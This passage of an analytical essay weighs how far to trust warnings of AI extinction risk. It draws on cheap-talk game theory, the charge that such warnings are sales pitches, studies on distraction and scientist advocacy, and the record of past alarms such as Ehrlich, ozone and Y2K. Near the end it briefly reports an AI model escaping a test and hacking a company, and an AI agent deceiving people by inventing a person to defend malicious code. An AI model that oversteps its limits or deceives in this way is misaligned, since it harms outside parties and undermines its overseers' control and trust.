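With a gap of 20 points, the expert says "high" 90% of the time. This is not lying, because both people understand that "high" means any danger above 10. So an interest in alarm can produce the near-constant alarm described at the start of this report, even if the expert is competent and the listener is not fooled. The rare "low" is very informative, because it means the danger is below 10.

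The direction of the expert's interest matters as much as its size. If the expert wanted 10 points less precaution than the listener, the threshold for saying "high" would be 70, and a listener who heard "high" would prepare for a danger of 85 rather than 65. This is why people give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest.

Even someone who only wants to make a sale can sometimes convey information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better, because praising one means admitting that the other is worse, but can't credibly call both excellent. Making the comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds and leaves the buyer better off too. By the same logic, an organisation that always wants the public to be more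 worried might still be believed about which of two dangers is greater. Wolitzky warns that results of this kind may not hold if the speaker's preferences change slightly.

### Reputation and sacrifice

Listeners often don't know what a speaker wants. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) found that a speaker in this position benefits from becoming credible by consistently giving listeners accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from using that reputation to mislead them. A dishonest adviser therefore has good reason to be accurate about small matters while waiting for a large one, so a good record is a weaker safeguard when more is at stake.

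This is a problem for warnings of extinction, because no stakes are higher. Reputation also depends on repetition, and an expert who exaggerates the danger of the next ten years can enjoy the attention for most of a decade before anyone can check. Sobel's theory fits weather forecasters and stockbrokers much better than people who warn of something that can happen only once.

A costly signal can be credible even if the speaker has no long record. Heller contrasts cheap talk with Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find too burdensome. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) examines a speaker who can visibly destroy some of their own wealth as well as talk. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks had already shown that this option can let a speaker convey more.

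Resigning from a well-paid job is the nearest equivalent for an AI researcher, but some resignations cost more than others. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, points to reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. If so, he probably gave up less than a long-serving colleague would have, since technology companies usually hand over shares gradually. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to be freer to talk about the dangers of AI, but he was 75 and already famous. Daniel Kokotajlo made a clearer sacrifice when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.)

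A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. The science writer Philip Ball believes that Coxon left because he was truly worried and that Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, was acting in good faith, but he still rejects what they say in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to go and work on it, so the views of company employees can be skewed even if they are all honest.

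### Does the end of the world sell software?

Critics call warnings that work as advertising "criti-hype". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines the term as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most persuasive version of the charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and that the people who warn of them need not intend to sell anything. But he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings that could value them at around a trillion dollars. Investors can justify such prices only if they believe that the technology is the most powerful in history, and an extinction warning implies that it is. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes,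 "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) likewise interprets the warnings as a claim that the insiders' work "demands unprecedented investment".

Serazio's argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to lie. A company could let its researchers speak freely and benefit from the publicity. It would then have an interest in alarm even if none of its employees did.

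There is little evidence that extinction warnings raise sales or investment. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies' advertisements promise help with book clubs and fan letters. The warnings might be aimed at investors instead, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell in the days after Coxon's resignation. A successful pitch to investors should have the opposite effect, although a few days of trading prove little because share prices move for many reasons.

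A second version of the charge is that the warnings invite favourable rules. Jones suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies ask for laws whose compliance costs keep out smaller rivals. The editors of *Nature* made nearly the opposite accusation in 2023, writing that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted by Huw Price, the philosopher whose argument for a low bar appears earlier).

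Critics can use the same motive, self-interest, to explain why companies call for regulation and why they resist it. Both explanations can be true if companies want rules about distant dangers and none about present ones. But a theory that explains opposite behaviors by the same motive is very hard to refute, and critics rightly find that fault in many of the warnings.

It is unclear whether an AI company gains more from alarm or from reassurance. It wants investors to think its product is powerful, which favours alarm, but it also wants governments and customers to think the product is safe, which favours reassurance. In the numerical example, "high" meant 65 from a speaker with an interest in alarm and 85 from one with an interest in reassurance. A listener who can't tell which interest is stronger should take "high" to mean something between 65 and 85.

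Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This statement deserves more weight than his percentage, because a company hoping to reassure regulators would be unlikely to choose that message.

The heads of leading labs have mostly said things that carried little risk for them, and the joint statements they signed didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Lennard reports that in September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk went further and urged a slowdown. A real slowdown could cost their companies a great deal of revenue, but they lose almost nothing by calling for one. A slowdown that bound every company would also protect the position of those already ahead. A company that offered to slow down first, and let outsiders verify that it had, would send a much stronger signal.

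### People with nothing to sell

Many of the people who warn about AI don't work for AI companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are professors, and Hinton left the industry before making his best-known statements. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence still, because its respondents filled in a questionnaire instead of making a public announcement. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise share prices.

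Academics have interests too, since alarm can bring them grants, book sales and invitations to speak. But their interests differ from those of a company preparing to sell shares, and agreement among people with different interests is more informative than agreement among people who all gain in the same way. The 1,300 company employees who signed Pacing the Frontier work for rivals but share an industry, so their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number from people with more varied interests.

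In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate for everyone by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand. If he is right, academics and journalists may repeat the industry's story without being paid to, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is possible, but Ball's own history of these warnings counts against it. He mentions Stephen Hawking's prophecies, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the companies to stop.

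A speaker's interest in a claim makes their warning weaker evidence, by pushing the likelihood ratio towards 1, but it doesn't make the claim false. If you think a company researcher would have sounded the alarm whether or not AI was dangerous, the alarm is no reason to think AI is more dangerous or safer than you believed before. Some critics go from "they would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true", which doesn't follow even if they completely distrust the speaker.

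Listeners can avoid much of the problem by asking for evidence they can check. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from communication with verifiable information, where the facts limit what a speaker can say. Ball is most convincing on this point. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he cited an incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Ball observes that citing it required no inside knowledge, and that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Ball also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes the incident to poor security. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

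Mitchell's and Coxon's explanations are compatible, because a company that makes such mistakes with today's models could make them with more dangerous ones. People can argue about the incident from public facts without deciding whom to trust, which is what matters for credibility.

### How sure must a sceptic be?

Price thinks the bar for setting aside a catastrophic risk should be "exceedingly high". Wrongly ignoring such a risk could kill billions of people, while wrongly taking it seriously does far less harm, so those who want to dismiss it bear more of the burden of proof. He asks whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are mistaken.

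His argument bears directly on the sales-pitch charge. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that Hubinger's figure of 10% is pure salesmanship and that there is no danger at all, but would otherwise accept it. The remaining 1% still leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction:

$$1\% \times 10\% = 0.1\%$$

A risk of one in 1,000 is 10,000 times the limit of one in 10 million that Price takes from commercial aviation. To get below that limit, the sceptic would need to be so sure that the warning is salesmanship that they expected to be wrong less than once in a million times, and nobody can read other people's motives that well.

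Price also points out that people who dismiss warnings have interests of their own. NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. The managers had a launch schedule to keep, which gave them an interest in the lower figure. Similarly, anyone who profits from rapid AI development gains if the public ignores the warnings. Price recommends ignoring attacks on the motives of those who warn, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. They do when the speaker is a company employee, so his recommendation helps more with warnings from academics.

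The worry is that this reasoning would justify any alarm. A stranger could announce a 10% chance that a new kind of phone mast will kill everyone, and you can't be 99.9999% sure that the stranger is wrong either. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but this can't screen out interested speakers, who can claim 10% as easily as one in a billion. He also thinks society has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. This is a better answer, although Ball disputes AI researchers' expertise on this question.

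The argument holds up if one judges the danger separately from the speaker. The stranger would probably have made the announcement whether or not phone masts were dangerous, so it doesn't change the probability of danger, which for an arbitrary threat of this kind is far below one in 10 million. High stakes don't raise that probability. AI is different because the survey answers and the professors' arguments would remain even if one discarded every statement by a company employee. The bar for dismissing a particular person's warning about AI can therefore be much lower than the bar for dismissing the danger itself, which should be very high.

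Price's rule also applies only to what we should take seriously. It doesn't require us to do whatever the person raising the alarm asks. Research and safety testing cost little compared with the possible loss. A long halt to AI development would have serious downsides, including delays to useful medicines, and its supporters would have to show that it reduces the danger.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

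Lennard mainly objects that the extinction debate gives companies an easy excuse to ignore the damage AI is already doing, whatever the executives believe. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen, intentionally or not. The 2023 *Nature* editorial compared such claims to "a magician's sleight of hand".

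Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

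Participants in three of the groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content. Everyone then rated various outcomes. In the third experiment they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

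The headlines about catastrophe increased participants' belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

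The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many comparisons, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. With 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, one or two stray results are to be expected.

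These experiments concern AI extinction risk itself, whereas most research on warnings concerns other hazards, such as tornadoes. But each participant saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, and years of front-page coverage might have a different effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it concludes from Hoes and Gilardi that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Lennard and Stilgoe are mainly worried about what companies and governments do. Even if citizens can worry about two things at once, a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also distinguishes public concern from funding and political agendas, and considers the effect on the latter an open question.

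Price answers that anyone who regulates AI has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made about the technology now will limit later choices. He is right about how things ought to work. Researchers could compare budgets and bills before and after the major statements to measure whether extinction warnings have in fact taken money or legislative time from other problems.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

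Speakers can also have a political interest. John Kotcher, a communication researcher at George Mason University, told Eos that scientists face "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy" (*Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*). In a national experiment published in 2017, he and his colleagues tested whether the fear behind that pressure, that advocacy hurts scientists' credibility, is justified. His colleague Vraga describes six statements by a scientist, ranging from plain information to endorsements, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

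In an experiment by Kotcher's team, a fictitious scientist lost no credibility by calling for a "strong effort" against climate change, according to the blogger dana1981 (2017) in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations, which reduced the scientist's credibility. The team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to take part in certain forms of advocacy. *Advocacy*, an article based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, mentions that this holds especially for widely accepted measures such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

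Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss of trust. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. These are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' trust rose by about 0.1 on the first measure and hardly at all on the second. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the one from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had seen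 the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell too, though by much less. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

The two experiments differ most obviously in what the scientists advocated. Zhang explains the contrast with a scale proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, on which advocacy becomes riskier as it relies more on the speaker's own values. Asking for lower emissions falls partway along this scale, and telling people how to vote is near its riskiest end. The speakers also differed, since Kotcher's participants had never heard of the scientist, while *Nature* had a reputation for neutrality to lose.

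Crawford and Sobel's model suggests another reason why endorsing a candidate might reduce trust more than calling for lower emissions. An endorsement tells supporters of the other candidate that the speaker's aims are far from theirs, so they should expect to learn less from anything the speaker says. A climate scientist who calls for lower emissions reveals almost nothing new about their aims. One of Zhang's results fits this explanation well. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. If the message had merely annoyed people, their prior expectations shouldn't have mattered so much.

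Both experiments measured reactions to a single message, and Zhang doesn't know how long the effects lasted. Participants in such studies also rarely hear from the other side. *Controversy matters*, another study of scientists who advocate, acknowledges that its participants read a short excerpt from an opinion article with no counter-message. Outside the laboratory, opponents would quickly question an advocate's motives.

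Protest is a more demanding form of advocacy, and its supporters see it as a signal of urgency, according to *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*. It may not persuade many people. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) described protests to 2,856 Americans and varied whether an environmental scientist endorsed or joined them. The researchers had predicted that the scientist's involvement would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not.

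None of these experiments on advocacy deals with extinction risk. People had firm opinions about climate change and Donald Trump long before the experiments began, whereas many have not yet connected AI risk with a party. This probably makes trust easier to keep for now, but also easier to lose through a careless endorsement. Both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, so supporters of either American party would find it hard to read as propaganda for the other. The Doomsday Clock's board, which already faces charges of partisanship, took a greater risk in 2026 when it attacked "President Trump's war on renewable energy". Kotcher's results suggest that criticising a policy is fairly safe, but the phrase also names a president, and no experiment has yet measured how much that damages credibility.

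## What became of earlier warnings of catastrophe?

People who can't follow the technical arguments about AI and don't trust themselves to judge the motives behind them can still look at how earlier warnings turned out. At first glance, the record is terrible. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the ways people have expected industrial technology to end civilisation: nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics and says that all the earlier ones proved wrong.

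### Forecasts that reached their date

In the most systematic count, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse, 48 of which had passed their date without one by the end of 2020. In a note to their data in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019), they explain that they found the predictions through internet searches and other online sources, and that all came from public figures. They give no rule for what to include. A search like this will tend to find notorious failures, because people who enjoy failed predictions post them online.

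The 48 failed forecasts also amount to far fewer than 48 separate tests, because they concern one planet and many of the same years, so a single collapse could have fulfilled dozens of them. Suppose each forecaster had claimed only a 10% chance of disaster. If the disasters were unrelated, the chance of avoiding all 48 would be about 0.6%, and the fact that none occurred would be strong evidence against the forecasters. If all the forecasts described the same event, the chance of avoiding it would be 90%. The true chance is somewhere in between, but nobody can say exactly where.

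Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, and that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. If so, people disproportionately remember the confident apocalyptic forecasts, many of which didn't come from scientists, and careful experts may lose credibility because of other people's mistakes.

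### Certain war and certain famine

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) discusses older warnings in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, an essay prompted by the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He quotes the historian Arnold Toynbee, who wrote after the Second World War that the war "was not the climax of this crescendo movement" of ever greater wars. The diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most prominent scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it.

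These men expressed near certainty, and 47 years without a third world war refute Morgenthau about as strongly as any evidence could. Those years are much weaker evidence against someone who in 1979 had put the risk at 1% a year. Mueller's examples show that eminent people can be badly overconfident, but not that the danger was imaginary.

One of his examples even counts against dismissing such warnings. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. That war came and killed tens of millions of people. Civilisation survived, and armies hardly used the chemical weapons people had feared, but anyone who took the warning seriously was still closer to the truth than someone who dismissed it.

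Mueller thinks today's AI alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau. He writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right". This is a fair complaint about accountability, because ten safe years would hardly count against a 10% forecast. But an expert who sincerely believes the risk is 10% can't honestly give a higher number to make the forecast easier to test.

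The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed forecast of catastrophe, and his death in March 2026 reopened the argument about it. He wrote in a 1967 article that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, 2026). A year later, in his book *The Population Bomb*, he moved the famines into the 1970s and said they would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026).

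Even Paul Ehrlich's defenders accept that his famine prediction was wrong. Population Connection, an advocacy group he helped to found under another name, puts famine deaths since the late 1960s at several million in *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death*, so his figure was perhaps 50 to 100 times too high. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million. Population Connection argues that Ehrlich could not have foreseen the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops) and that critics ignore his other environmental warnings. The first point is true but doesn't help him much, because if he couldn't foresee what would happen to harvests, he shouldn't have been certain about famine.

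No one can credit Paul Ehrlich's 1968 warning with averting the famines he predicted, because he had said that no programme could avert them. Plant breeders had also been working on the new high-yield crops since well before 1968.

*Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) says the work of Ehrlich and his wife Anne encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, though it also helped make contraception more widely available. Huw Price argues for a low bar for taking warnings seriously because he assumes that wrongly taking a danger seriously does far less harm than wrongly ignoring it. That is surely right when the danger is extinction, but Ehrlich's false alarm shows that the lesser harm can still include suffering for millions of people, depending on the remedy.

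### Ozone and the millennium bug

Ozone is the clearest counterexample to the think tank's claim that all the earlier alarms proved wrong. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and certain industrial chemicals destroy it. The UN's weather agency, WMO, issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025). In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals, and every country has since ratified it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals high above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

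It is hard to tell from a single year whether the Montreal Protocol is working. In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the larger hole to the weather and says that the long-term recovery is on track.

WMO has an interest in presenting the ozone treaty as a success, since it issued one of the early warnings. But scientists can measure each step, from the chemicals to the ozone, so crediting the treaty doesn't depend on trusting WMO. How much credit the warning deserves is less clear. The treaty came twelve years after the 1975 statement, and British scientists had reported the ozone hole in 1985, so politicians were by then responding to damage they could see on a map. An AI takeover or a nuclear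 war might not begin with partial damage that is visible and reversible.

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so computers might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at about $300 billion. Only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000.

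Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that afterwards "everyone claimed victory". Those who had expected no trouble said they had been right, and those who had organised the repairs said they had prevented it. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a column for computing professionals published soon afterwards in Communications of the ACM, argued that serious social disruption could have occurred if media hype hadn't sped up the repairs.

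This argument can be tested, because some countries and many small businesses had done very little to prepare for Y2K. The dominant view beforehand was that they would suffer badly. Governments advised travellers to avoid places such as Italy and Russia, and embassies there sent non-essential staff home. But the unprepared countries came through about as well as the prepared ones. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), an economist's study, concludes that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected".

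The Conversation's article, which Down To Earth reprinted, replies that critics overlook the software patches for the bug. A business that did nothing could have benefited from its suppliers' repairs. This must be part of the explanation, but it doesn't cover systems that companies wrote for themselves, and the people who issued the travel advice also knew about patches. Most likely, the bug was real and worth fixing, but the alarm greatly exaggerated what would happen to those who didn't fix it.

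The two cases suggest that crediting a warning with averting a disaster requires either a mechanism scientists understand and can measure, as with ozone, or a comparison group, as with Y2K. Neither is available for nuclear war. Kennette Benedict may be right that leaders prevented a nuclear catastrophe by heeding warnings, but there is no comparable world in which leaders ignored them, and nobody knows how likely war would have been without the treaties.

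### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Lists of failed predictions leave out the warnings that were right. The European Environment Agency's series *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, by contrast, mostly covers hazards that governments ignored despite warnings. For the first volume, the editors also asked industry for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable examples. For the second, published in 2013, two researchers searched for such cases.

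In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find 88 cases that someone had described as regulation of a minor or nonexistent risk. They checked each case against scientific reviews, using those by international bodies where possible. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. The table counts the verdicts in their full list.

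| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, passive smoking and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
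| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms in 88 cases, or under 5%, and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They may be right for regulators, but their figure is too low as a measure of how often alarms are false. They exclude the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, but it was a false alarm in any ordinary sense. Large studies found no link with autism, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Comparing only the 28 real risks with the four false alarms, and leaving out the unsettled and mixed cases, gives one false alarm in eight. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false too, which is probably too harsh, raises the share to 15 in 43, or 35%.

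Critics of regulation chose these cases because they considered them bad examples, so even that ratio isn't the false alarm ratio for warnings in general. Still, it is striking that more of the cases turned out to be real risks than false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, which may have influenced their count. Their rules make it easier for a case to qualify as a real risk than as a false alarm. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although the official assessment found no known harm to most forests. An exaggerated warning can therefore count as a correct one, even though people who had expected forests to die would remember the exaggeration. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. *Categorizing Mistaken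 False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier journal article, described the method.

Most of the 88 cases involve chemicals and consumer products, whose victims eventually show up in health statistics. The swine flu scare is the closest of them to a global catastrophe. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme stopped, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.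 The disease was more common among the vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner think the 1976 decision was defensible given what people knew at the time, which seems right because the stakes were high. But one member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee's minutes show no real discussion of the idea. Unanimity concealed an option that would have done much less damage if the experts were wrong. Rode and Fischbeck similarly argue that climate scientists who want to appear unanimous can undermine their own credibility.

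### Seventy-nine quiet years

Extinction warnings differ from these earlier warnings because nobody would survive to see them proved right, so even the best forecasters of human extinction would have a public record with no successes. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Ehrlich's famines and most versions of Morgenthau's war, by contrast, would have left billions of witnesses who could have seen that the two men were right.

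The success rate is therefore useless, but one can still ask how likely a quiet record was if the warners were right. From 1947, when the Doomsday Clock first appeared, to 2026 is 79 years. If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, and $r$ stands for that yearly risk, the chance of getting through all 79 is

$$P(\text{79 quiet years}) = (1-r)^{79}$$

The table applies this to three values of $r$ and shows how likely each should now seem to someone who considered them equally likely in 1947.

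| Yearly risk | Chance of 79 quiet years | Belief in 1947 | Belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 66% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 32% |
| 5% | 2% | 33% | 1% |

Survival has almost eliminated the highest estimate and left the middle one about where it was.

Decades without a catastrophe are also less reassuring than they feel. Under the beliefs in the last column of the table, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the *next* 79 years is still about 24%, and roughly three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the yearly risk is 1%. A column in To Vima presents it as reassuring that humanity has so far survived the atom bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution. This should comfort people who feared the worst, but it does little to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. Letting the risk vary from year to year wouldn't change this much, because the chance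 of getting through a period without a catastrophe depends mainly on the total risk over that period.

Too little time has passed to judge the warnings about AI by whether a catastrophe has occurred. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out three and a half years ago. If the risk were 1% a year, roughly what Hubinger's 10% per decade implies, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been about 97%. And hardly anyone who warns about AI thinks the risk was as high in 2023 as it will be when the systems are more capable.

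### Only survivors can look back

The fact that only survivors can look back could weaken even the modest conclusion about nuclear risk. If a catastrophe would leave nobody alive, everyone who looks back over 79 years will find that none happened, whatever the risk was, so its absence would seem to be no evidence about the risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this effect in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow. Disasters that would have prevented us from existing can't appear in our records, so we may underestimate how often they happen.

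One argument for still counting survival as evidence starts with 1,000 worlds that each have a yearly extinction risk of 5% and another 1,000 with a risk of 0.1%. After 79 years, about 17 of the first group and 924 of the second would still have people. People who don't know which kind of world they live in should therefore put the odds that it is the safer kind at more than 50 to 1, even though everyone able to make that estimate lives in a world that survived. Critics object that we aren't a random draw from a collection of worlds, since there may be only one.

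The philosopher John Leslie offered a comparison that doesn't assume many worlds. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every marksman misses. The prisoner can wonder why only because he survived, but that is a poor reason not to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. This seems right, and it favours treating survival as evidence, though philosophers still disagree.

A nuclear war would very probably leave many survivors who would remember it, so the 79 years without one are ordinary evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The dispute matters only for the much smaller risk of a war that killed everybody. People can also observe close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis, which are some evidence that the risk of nuclear war was not negligible.

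### From GPT-2 to the incidents of 2026

AI companies also have a short record of warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version in what it called an experiment. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. Over the following months OpenAI released larger and larger versions, while two young computer scientists built and published a copy of the full model. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full model itself, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

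OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm about that model, which was feeble by current standards, and the feared flood of fake text did not follow its release. But the warning was correct, if several years early, about where the technology was heading. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its much better models, although none had gained much of an audience. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding GPT-2 and got a lot of publicity, so the decision was weak evidence of sincerity. However, unlike most of the other warners in this section, OpenAI stated what it was afraid of, looked for signs of it, and withdrew the alarm when it found none.

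The alarm of 2026 had stronger grounds than earlier warnings. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic's executives came to fear that Mythos, their latest model, could defeat cybersecurity and that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

Later events supported the fear that AI would make hackers more effective. Michael Shermer, a science writer and longstanding critic of apocalyptic thinking, accepts this in *AI Apocalypse Redux* (2026), writing that one person with an AI model can now do what used to take a team of specialists. He mentions that hackers using AI tools broke into the European Commission's personnel systems in October. He also shows how easily people exaggerate the danger. In November, some suspected that a single hidden cause, possibly AI running amok, was behind outages at Microsoft, several banks and the American air traffic system. Shermer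 traces the Microsoft and Chase failures to software bugs and the air traffic stoppage to work on network equipment.

The evidence on AI escaping human control is more mixed. For years, safety researchers had warned that a capable system given a goal may pursue it by harmful means nobody asked for, including deception. The OpenAI model that hacked another company during a test and the Claude agent that invented a person to defend its malicious code both confirm that specific warning. They don't confirm the forecast that AI will take over or kill everyone. Careless engineering contributed to the OpenAI case, and neither system gained lasting power over people.

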